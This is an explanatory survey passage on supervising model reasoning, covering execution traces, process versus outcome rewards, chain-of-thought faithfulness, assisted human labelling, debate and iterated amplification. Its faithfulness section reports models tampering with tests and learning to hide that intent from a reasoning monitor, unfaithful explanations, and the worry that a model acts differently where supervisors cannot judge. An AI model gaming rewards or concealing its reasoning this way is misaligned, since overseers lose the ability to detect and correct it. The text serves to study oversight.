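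Training on execution traces requires a program that already solves the task. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) calls this need for traces an important limitation of NPI. It replaces the traces with tests of whether each program finished correctly. This removes the need for a working solution, but the network no longer gets labels on individual steps and has to find the steps by search.

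### Execution traces for language models

Language models usually learn from the text of code, not from records of what it does when it runs. Since 2025, several teams have added large numbers of these records, called execution traces, to the training data. The models have become much better at predicting what code will do, but the evidence that they write better code is weaker.

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, ran about 300,000 Python functions on automatically generated inputs and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the results. They tested it on CruxEval, a benchmark for predicting the output of short functions. A version trained to give the output directly was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a version trained to first write out the variables after every line.

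Small errors add up over a long trace. In another version, the model saw only the latest state of the program and predicted the next one. It got 96.3% of individual states entirely right, but only 73.3% of final outputs. The two figures are consistent, since its successful predictions took 8.3 lines on average and 0.963 to the power of 8.3 is 0.73. But the errors were not evenly spread. On a simple binary counter, the same version once made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Most of its mistakes on CruxEval involved picking characters out of strings or other basic string operations, so they were largely systematic, even though the training labels came from a real interpreter.

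*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, tested traces on a larger scale. In 8-billion-parameter models, adding line-by-line execution traces to the training data raised accuracy at predicting program outputs on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. It barely changed the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, which has some flawed tests (18.6% to 18.4%). Adding recordings of a software agent editing files and running commands then raised that share to 22.1%. The recordings probably helped more than the traces because they are much closer to the work the benchmark requires.

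Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found no conclusive improvement in writing code. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of presenting traces to three models. In program repair, only a format that describes the execution in ordinary language beat training without traces, and only by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The study mostly supplied the trace as extra information for fixing a bug, whereas the models that improved on CruxEval had to predict the trace themselves. Showing a model a trace may therefore teach it less than having it predict one. *ExecVerify* (2026) cites an earlier finding that raw traces made models worse at repairing programs.

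The most encouraging result on writing code comes from *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026), in which models check their own code by predicting its output. A language model first rewrote execution traces as plain explanations. Training on these explanations raised accuracy at predicting outputs on CruxEval from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. After further training, models wrote several solutions to a programming problem, predicted what each would output on the example tests, and submitted the one that seemed to pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points.

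Rewriting the traces loses part of their guarantee, though. Maimon and colleagues discarded any explanation whose final output differed from the real one, but this filter would still pass an explanation with a wrong intermediate value and the right final output.

### Grading the answer or grading the steps

That filter is an example of outcome supervision, which labels only the final answer. Process supervision labels each step. Suppose a model is asked how many pens a child has after starting with 2 boxes of 2 pens and buying 3 more, and it writes "2 + 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7". The answer is correct, but the first step adds boxes to pens when it should multiply. Process supervision would mark that step as wrong. Outcome supervision would reward the whole solution, and a model that learns this method will get the wrong answer when there are 5 boxes.

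Outcome labels also don't identify which step made a solution fail. If one bad step in a ten-step solution leads to a wrong answer, training on the outcome discourages the nine good steps too. This may average out over many examples, since good steps appear more often in successful solutions, but a label on the faulty step shows where the error is without needing those examples.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first detailed comparison of process and outcome supervision in language models, using grade-school problems. Outcome supervision produced about as many correct final answers as process supervision and needed fewer labels. In these experiments, however, getting correct reasoning steps required either process supervision or a reward model that imitated it. The best results reduced wrong final answers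 from 16.8% in earlier work to 12.7%, and reduced the share of correct-answer solutions with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The second improvement may not matter to someone who needs only the answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to reuse the method on problems with no answer key.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that labelling steps helps with final answers too. People labelled the steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct.

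The researchers then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had the reward model choose one. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran smaller experiments in which both learned from the same solutions, and process supervision still did better. Today's best models solve these problems easily, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The high cost of labelling is still relevant, because every step needed a person who could tell whether it was right.

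### Step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced those people with a calculation. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that point several times, and a program checks how many of the continuations reach the known answer:

score of a step = continuations that reach the known answer / all continuations

"Hard estimation" labels the step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so it is a more lenient rule despite its name. With rewards based on automatic labels, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

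The method mislabels the solution about pens. After "2 + 2 = 4", nearly every continuation will add 3 and reach 7. If all eight do, the faulty step scores 8/8, because the wrong operation happens to give the right number.

A model can also recover from a mistake, or reach the right answer by luck. Suppose each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the known answer. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the lenient rule labels the step as correct more often than not. With 32 continuations, the chance rises to 97%, so more computing makes this error more common. Using the fraction of continuations that succeed avoids this problem, because the score settles at 0.1 as continuations are added. But a correct first step in a very hard problem might also score 0.1, because the model rarely solves it. The score measures the model's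 chance of success from that step, which is often related to whether the step is correct but is not the same thing.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that this weakness matters in practice. Their paper *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that reward models trained on such labels were worse at finding mistakes than those trained on labels from people or from a model acting as judge. They got better results by keeping only the examples on which the continuations and the judging model agreed. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing its reasoning model R1 in 2025, but did not adopt the approach. It found that steps were hard to define and label correctly, and that the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

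Most of these difficulties disappear when a program can calculate the correct value of each step. In *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model adds print statements that display a program's variables at certain points. An interpreter runs the program to get the true values. The model being trained predicts these values and receives a reward of 1 for each one it gets right.

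A program might set x to 3 + 4, set y to 2x and return y − 4. If the model predicts 7, 13 and 10, the final answer is correct but the middle value should be 14. An outcome reward would be 1, while the step rewards are 1, 0 and 1. The training method also gives a correct step more credit when more of the later steps are correct, on the assumption that it was more useful. This idea comes partly from *Math-Shepherd*, but a wrong step gets no such credit even if all the later steps are correct.

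The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on CruxEval, compared with 86.0% for an earlier model of the same size whose training rewarded final outputs. On REval, which tests knowledge of what happens during a program's execution, it scored 82.9%, compared with 72.3% for the earlier model. The two models differ in other ways too, so the step rewards may not account for the whole gain. *StepCodeReasoner* also overstates how well its rewards work when it claims that they effectively rule out right answers from flawed reasoning, because the interpreter checks the predicted values but not the explanations between them, and the method puts no checkpoints inside loops.

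*ExecVerify* similarly turns traces into questions about the order in which a program's lines run and how its data changes. Most reasoning outside programming can't be run through an interpreter to get the answers. In mathematics, DeepSeekMath-V2 instead uses a trained model to judge proofs.

### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

Step labels can establish that each step is correct, but not that the model used those steps to reach its answer. Researchers call a written trace faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Faithfulness matters more to someone who reads the trace to find out whether the model cheated or relied on something it shouldn't have than to someone who only wants a sound solution, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it.

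Traces of code execution are simple to check, because an interpreter can verify every step that a model writes. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues checked them this way, the version that predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly produced an entirely correct trace only 75.5% of the time. About 4% of its correct answers therefore came with an error in the trace. On longer programs with nested loops, the figure for one version was 8%. Some of these errors may have concerned variables that had no effect on the output. In other cases, the model must have corrected itself without writing the correction down, or obtained the answer in some other way.

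A model's explanation of its choice can be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin et al. (2023) gave models example questions whose correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better, but still leave out a lot. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may be different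 now. The test also covers only one kind of omission, on questions that a model can often answer without writing much down.

On harder tasks, answers probably depend more on the written steps. On CruxEval, writing out the variables raised accuracy from 49.3% to 78.7%, so the text must have contributed to many of the answers. A model can also be made to depend on what it writes. In the version that saw only the latest state, any information about earlier steps had to pass through the written text. This version produced correct outputs and entirely correct traces at the same rate, 73.3%, but it was about five points less accurate than the version that could see its full history. The method would be hard to copy elsewhere because most reasoning has no equally compact "state" to pass along.

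Training can also make reasoning traces less informative. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while tampering with the tests always earns 1. The model sometimes writes down its plan to tamper, so the developer has a grader deduct 0.7 whenever the reasoning contains such a plan. Tampering after stating the plan now earns 0.3, which is less than honest work earns on average, but tampering without stating it still earns 1. Training therefore favours a model that tampers and writes innocent-looking reasoning, which the developer can no longer use to detect the tampering.

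In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and flag attempts to cheat on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught much more cheating when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers also used the flags to lower the reward, the model being trained cheated less at first. But with enough training, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its reasoning.

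Process supervision can run into the same problem, because it also rewards a model for how its reasoning looks to a grader. The risk is smallest when the grader checks facts, as an interpreter does, and greatest when it judges whether the reasoning seems sensible or well-intentioned. One way to limit the risk is to grade only the solution steps that the model shows the reader, not its private reasoning (often called its chain of thought).

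In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it does not show chains of thought to automated graders during reinforcement learning. This removes a direct incentive for the model to hide things, but it also means those graders cannot label the steps of the private reasoning. It does not make the reasoning faithful, because the model still receives no reward for reporting its reasons accurately. In the hint experiments, models often left out the reason for their answer even though they had not been penalised for mentioning it in their chains of thought.

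## Model assistants that help a person judge

An interpreter can check every line of an execution trace, but most answers need a human judge, who may lack the expertise or time to judge them well. An assistant model can help by drafting a label, answering questions or pointing out possible faults. The person still makes the decision, so the quality of the label depends on whether they can tell when the assistant is right.

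Leike thinks evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. He thinks this is why a reader can easily confirm a bug once someone has pointed it out, and why spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in.

The principle has exceptions. One of Leike's examples is that signing your name is easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. Some software bugs are also hard to confirm. If the only evidence is a long, complicated test case, the reviewer first has to check whether the test case is right, and may need a second assistant for that.

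An assistant that points out faults is also more useful for rejecting answers than for accepting them. One real bug is enough to reject a patch, but a reviewer who finds that all five reported bugs are false still doesn't know whether the assistant missed a real one.

The assistant can also be wrong. Suppose a reviewer marks 1,000 patches, half of them faulty. Working alone, the reviewer passes all the sound patches and catches 60% of the faulty ones. The reviewer then gets help from a critic, an assistant model that looks for faults. The critic identifies the real bug in 80% of the faulty patches but invents a bug in 30% of the sound ones. The reviewer still catches 60% of the faulty patches that the critic misses.

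| Reviewer | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Checks each criticism, accepting 95% of real bugs and 10% of invented ones | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Believes every criticism | 40 | 150 | 190 |

The critic is equally good in the last two rows. Nearly all of the improvement depends on the reviewer checking what it reports.

### Kinds of assistance

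| Kind | What the assistant provides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Draft label | A label to accept or edit | The person accepts a wrong draft |
| Question answering | Answers to whatever the person asks | False answers sound confident |
| Critique | Alleged faults in a proposed answer | It invents faults or misses real ones |
| Consultancy | One model's arguments for an answer | The model hides contrary evidence |
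| Debate | Arguments from two models on opposing sides | The more persuasive side is wrong |

A draft label can save the most work, but it gives the person little reason to look closely. Question answering lets the person choose what to investigate, but this only works if they know what to ask. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that each model would expose its opponent's false claims. Theorists have since worried that some arguments will be too tangled for a judge to assess.

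A person who questions a single assistant needs a way to decide which of its answers count as evidence. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) counts only checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing, since wrong answers can also come with plausible explanations. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements, but it breaks one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. If each check is a fresh random pick, it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, so it would be better to check all 20 requirements in order.

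Small checks are much more useful when a false claim fails them often. If a wrong answer fails each check at least half the time, as in a well-known randomised test of matrix multiplication, five checks reduce the chance of accepting it to about 3% or less. Each extra check also gives the person another chance to make a mistake and reject a true claim. Someone who does each check correctly 98% of the time has a 90% chance of completing five without a mistake, but only a 30% chance of completing 59. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove general versions of these limits, but their simulations used only models, so they have not measured how reliably people perform such checks.

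### Measuring whether assistance helps

To find out whether an assistant improves people's labels, researchers need to know the right labels. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem, now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts, who score the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Everyone would be in the same position with a model that surpassed all human experts, except that in sandwiching, experts can check afterwards whether the non-experts succeeded.

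Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had answer keys, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Each participant answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter chat model and a different 100 without it.

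| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They found ways to check its claims. In the reading task, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. On exam questions, they asked in a separate conversation whether each option was true or false, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

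The experiment was small, with five participants per task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant from each of the two tasks because those two people could outperform the model unaided. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do in the situation sandwiching is meant to imitate. This seems to have taught the participants little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Today's models would do far better on these questions on their own.

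Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, and they sometimes accepted false claims that they didn't know enough to question. The weighted vote gave 84 of the 100 exam answers the highest possible confidence, and 81% of those were right. So about 16 of the 22 wrong answers had the highest confidence, and a developer who sent only the less confident answers to an expert would have caught about six of the errors.

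Sandwiching is limited to tasks that experts can settle. Leike recommends a test without this limit. Researchers take real answers from a model and add a subtle flaw to a copy of each. They show each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy, with or without an assistant, and record whether the evaluator finds the flaw. They don't need to know whether the original was entirely correct, because they know they made the copy worse.

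It is hard to make the added flaws resemble natural ones. An assistant might detect flaws inserted by a model from their style, without identifying why the answer is wrong, and flaws inserted by people may be too easy to find. The test also measures only whether people catch the kinds of flaw that someone thought to add.

### Critiques and invented faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labellers looked for faults in summaries written by models, by people, and by people who had deliberately included a subtle error. Some labellers also saw critiques written by a model. Those who did found more faults in all three kinds of summary and gave lower ratings, while taking about the same time. The biggest increase was in minor faults, but the number of serious faults they reported also rose. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques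 they used.

That low editing rate could mean the critiques were good or the labellers accepted them too easily. We can't tell which from the number of reported faults, because it rises whether the extra faults are real or invented. Leike, who worked on the study, called the effect fairly subtle and acknowledged that the errors people had added weren't very hard to find.

OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites both projects as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but cautions that critics can also report problems that don't exist.

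Invented faults can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if they reach the training data. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, trained a model on video captions together with critiques of the first drafts, then asked it to tell drafts from corrected versions. It was right 89.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then damaged the critiques in three ways and trained the model again. Accuracy fell to 67.2% when the critiques identified errors without explaining how to fix them, to 56.6% when they omitted a needed correction, and to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing, when they contained a false correction.

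### Editing a model's draft

The critiques in that project came from people. The usual arrangement is pre-annotation, in which a model proposes a label and a person accepts or edits it. Commercial labelling software widely supports this, mainly because it saves time.

*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time model suggestions saved 18 volunteers. Each volunteer divided ten videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal (criminal, accidental or catastrophic). For five of the videos, they started from segments suggested by a model. The paper reports a median time saving of 35%, but only for the 72% of volunteers who worked faster with suggestions. Across all volunteers, the mean time per video fell by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds.

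The effect on quality is harder to determine. The researchers compared each volunteer's labels with a consensus of the six people who had labelled the same video, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Labels made with suggestions scored 0.64 and labels made without them 0.63, so the researchers concluded that the suggestions hadn't distorted people's judgement. But three of the six people had seen the suggestions, and if the suggestions had biased all three in the same direction, they would have biased the consensus too. Volunteers who saw suggestions also agreed more with one another (0.67 against 0.62). The researchers attribute this to less random variation in where people placed the boundaries, but people who simply followed the model would also agree more. It would have been a better test to compare the labels with a consensus of only the three unassisted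 people, or to include a few deliberately wrong suggestions.

Showing every voter the same suggested label can also cancel the benefit of a vote. Suppose the suggestion is wrong 5% of the time, and each person has a 50% chance of noticing when it is. One person's labels are then right 97.5% of the time. A majority of three is also right 97.5% of the time, because at least two of the three people miss the error in half of the cases where the suggestion is wrong. If each person notices only 30% of wrong suggestions, one person is right 96.5% of the time and the majority only 96.1%. When most people miss a typical error, adding voters makes the error more likely to survive.

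Cen and colleagues had a model draft a detailed description of a video, which a trained annotator then critiqued instead of editing the text. The model revised the description to match the critique, and the annotator adjusted the critique until the revised description was accurate. In one case, the draft described three skaters on an ice rink. The annotator pointed out a fourth and corrected the description of what several of them were wearing. About 95% of descriptions needed only one round.

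This didn't save time. The process took about 15 minutes per video, the same as untrained crowd workers took to write a description from scratch in a pilot study. But the descriptions were longer, at 405 words instead of 110, and apparently much more accurate. Raters gave the drafts an average of 3.9 out of 5 and the final versions a perfect 5.0. The raters were the project's own best annotators, who had trained on the same guidelines, so the perfect score means they saw nothing left to fix, but errors may have remained.

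Having to write a critique probably makes it harder to approve a draft without reading it. But the project also selected its annotators with unusual care. Of 600 applicants, about 30 scored high enough on the exams, and about 20 of those captioned videos. Training took six weeks to three months and was the project's largest cost. A team using the same workflow with ordinary crowd workers might benefit much less.

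### Consultancy and debate

Early tests of debate with human judges gave conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had better results in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). Their debaters could read a story that the judges could not see. Both human and model judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy.

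Two features of these experiments favoured debate. The judge couldn't see the story, so debaters could help just by quoting it, and debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. The consultant also had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, with nobody to contradict it. In a similar 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A developer labelling a program or a proof can usually show the judge everything, and has no reason to make a model argue against its own answer.

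Elasky and colleagues tested debate under these more realistic conditions. A strong model wrote an answer to one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, then argued for it. The same model also acted as a critic, writing whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model acted as the judge. It saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended its answer without a critic. The researchers could check every label because the problems came with tests or exact solutions.

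They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + incorrect uses + missed cases)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two values. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge passes all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, which sounds respectable. F1 is 140 / (140 + 30), or 0.82, for the verdict "correct", but 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that passes 63 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 21 of the 30 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 84% and a macro-F1 of 0.81.

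The researchers tried five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to estimate the share in which the judge had worked through the problem itself. The last two columns of the table give that share for consultancy and for debate.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
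|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable.

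In the pairings where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about the same share of correct answers. On the code problems, adding a second consultant, so that two models argued for their answers, did not close the gap to debate. The benefit therefore came from having a critic and not simply from using more compute.

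The researchers identified two conditions that separate the successful pairings from the others. First, the critic has to be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when shown only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no advantage. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so that ability alone isn't enough.

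Second, the judge has to check the critic's statement. The judges in the successful pairings nearly always did so, but the gpt-oss judge stopped checking most answers when a critic joined in and only summarised what the participants had said.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rounds, in which the two sides respond to each other, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who needs one label per answer could therefore use a single independent critique instead of a full debate. The later rounds might still be useful for training the debaters.

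Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers stress. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the results just as well.

In those three pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who only wanted accurate labels could have used the critic's verdicts without a judge. The main reason to keep a judge is that the critic might try to mislead, and this experiment gave the critic no incentive to do so. The results therefore suggest when a weaker judge can learn from an honest critic, but they are little evidence that it could avoid being misled by a dishonest one.

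### Why check a suggestion that is usually right?

People can also stop checking, as the gpt-oss judge did. Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that simple explanations increased people's trust in a model more than its accuracy justified. People and models also did worse together when the model answered before the person had tried the problem.

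One precaution is to have people record their own answer before they see the model's. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that measures like this, which make people think before they rely on a model, reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But these measures also use up much of the time that draft labels were supposed to save.

Paid annotators have a financial reason not to check. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, an annotator who approves everything will be right 99% of the time too. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse how this affects pay. In a simple case of their model, the assistant's suggestion is wrong with probability p. An annotator who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a wrong suggestion with probability e, and that effort costs them the equivalent of e²/2 dollars. If the employer pays R dollars for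 each correct label, the annotator's expected benefit is

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

This is highest when e = pR, so to get the annotator to catch 80% of wrong suggestions, the employer has to pay 0.8/p dollars per correct label. That is $8 if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and $80 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort costs the annotator 32 cents in both cases, and almost all of the employer's money pays for labels that would have been correct without it.

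Paying only for a random sample of checked labels has the same drawback, because the assistant is right on most of those as well. Yin, Su and Li prove that if pay depends only on which labels turn out to be correct, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the assistant's error rate approaches zero. It may grow much more slowly under a more elaborate rule than under a flat rate. Their model doesn't allow fines, which might motivate people more cheaply.

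They propose that the employer plant wrong suggestions on a small share of items and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects one. If the share is s and the bonus is b dollars, the annotator's best choice is e = sb, which doesn't depend on how accurate the assistant is. With planted errors on 5% of items and a bonus of $16, the annotator again catches 80% of wrong suggestions. The bonuses cost an average of 64 cents per item, on top of any basic pay.

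This works only if annotators can't recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin, Su and Li suggest altering the assistant's output or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Past mistakes look natural, but they include only those that somebody caught, so an annotator could earn every bonus and still approve an error that nobody has noticed before. In the researchers' experiments, planted errors and better selection of items reduced the budget needed by about 70% to 80%. But the annotators were simulated and their effort followed the formula, so the experiments don't show how real people would respond.

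Cen and colleagues used a different scheme with real annotators, who received a basic fee for each set of ten videos, a bonus if their accuracy was at least 90% on every task, and a deduction if it was too low on any of them. A second person reviewed their work and earned between $15 and $35 per set, with higher amounts for sets that contained more errors. This gives reviewers a reason to look for mistakes, but also to report ones that aren't there. Annotators could therefore appeal, and managers checked a random sample of the reviews. Those managers were the paper's authors, which is practical for about 4,000 videos but probably not for millions.

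### When the gap in ability grows

Paying people more doesn't help if they can't tell whether the assistant is right. Leike imagines extending supervision in levels. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone. With its help, they can judge harder tasks, which lets them train an assistant that helps with even harder ones. He sees a central difficulty in knowing when to trust an assistant whose work people can no longer evaluate directly. A model might also detect which tasks its supervisors can't judge and behave differently on them.

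Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were also harder to criticise. A critic must know more than the judge to be useful, but its claims may be harder to check the more its knowledge exceeds the judge's.

Engels, Baek and colleagues measured the overall effect in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), using four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: the social deduction game Mafia, debate, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They measured differences in ability as gaps in Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point for every ten the opponent scores. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, for the same rating gap, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other games. In all four games, it succeeded less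 often as the overseen system became stronger.

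## Iterated amplification: building hard labels from easier ones

Leike's levels of supervision depend on people judging finished answers with a model's help. In iterated amplification, a person instead splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers into a label. The model trains on that label and becomes a better assistant for harder questions. Nobody has to know the answer to a hard question in advance. But each label depends on the model's own earlier answers, so a mistake on an easy question can end up in the labels for many harder ones.

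### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues define the method with four components:

- H is the human expert, who splits questions and combines answers.
- X is the model being trained. It answers a question in one go, without help.
- Amplify^H(X) is H working with copies of X. H asks a subquestion and X answers it. After a fixed number k of these exchanges, H answers the original question.
- H′ is a second model, which learns to imitate H.

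X trains on far more labels than a person could produce, so H′, a model that imitates the human H, takes H's place. Imitating H should take much less data than learning the whole task, because H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question Q from a chosen distribution D, and H answers it with X's help. The system stores the whole transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), which contains each subquestion, X's answer to it and H's final answer.
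2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. The system draws more questions and answers them with Amplify^H′(X), in which H′ takes the person's place. It stores only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. X trains on the (Q, A) pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

The first three processes together are amplification in the broad sense, and the last is distillation, in which X learns to give in one pass an answer that took several calls to produce.

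H has to keep answering some questions throughout training so that H′ stays up to date. Early in training, X's answers are random, so the transcripts from that stage show H coping with useless replies and contain little about how H would combine good ones.

X's target also changes during training. At first, H can only answer questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, which gives X better answers to copy. Each improvement in X also improves Amplify^H(X), so X is always learning to copy a system a little more capable than itself. To keep the target steadier, the researchers generated labels with a running average of X's recent weights instead of the latest ones.

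### The 13th power of a permutation

One of the test tasks is small enough to work through by hand. A permutation σ sends each member of a set to another member, and σᵏ(x) is where x ends up after k applications. Take the permutation of the numbers 1 to 8 that follows this loop:

1 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 2 → 7 → 4 → 6 → 1

The question is the value of σ¹³(1). H's rule is to halve the power, rounding down, and apply the smaller power twice. If the original power was odd, H applies σ once more. So σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))), and H proceeds as follows:

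1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 4.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(4), and X answers 2.
3. H looks up σ(2) in the permutation and finds 7.

H's answer is 7, which anyone can confirm by counting 13 steps around the loop. The question "σ¹³(1)" and the label 7 are added as a pair to X's training data. When X trains on this pair, it receives the permutation but not the intermediate values 4 and 2.

Christiano and colleagues call a lookup such as σ(2) a primitive question. Its answer comes directly from the permutation, not from X, and is always correct. H sees the permutation only through these lookups. This restriction is meant to imitate a person consulting small parts of a document too long to read.

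X could answer the questions about σ⁶ because it had already trained on easier ones. The label for σ⁶(x) comes from applying σ³ twice, and the label for σ³(x) comes from three lookups, so each label takes only one round of splitting. Without X, H would need as many lookups as the power, such as 13 for σ¹³ and 63 for σ⁶³.

If X had wrongly answered 3 for σ⁶(1), the remaining steps would have been σ⁶(3) = 1 and σ(1) = 5, so the label would have been 5. Nothing in the calculation would have exposed the error.

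### Learning without an outside objective

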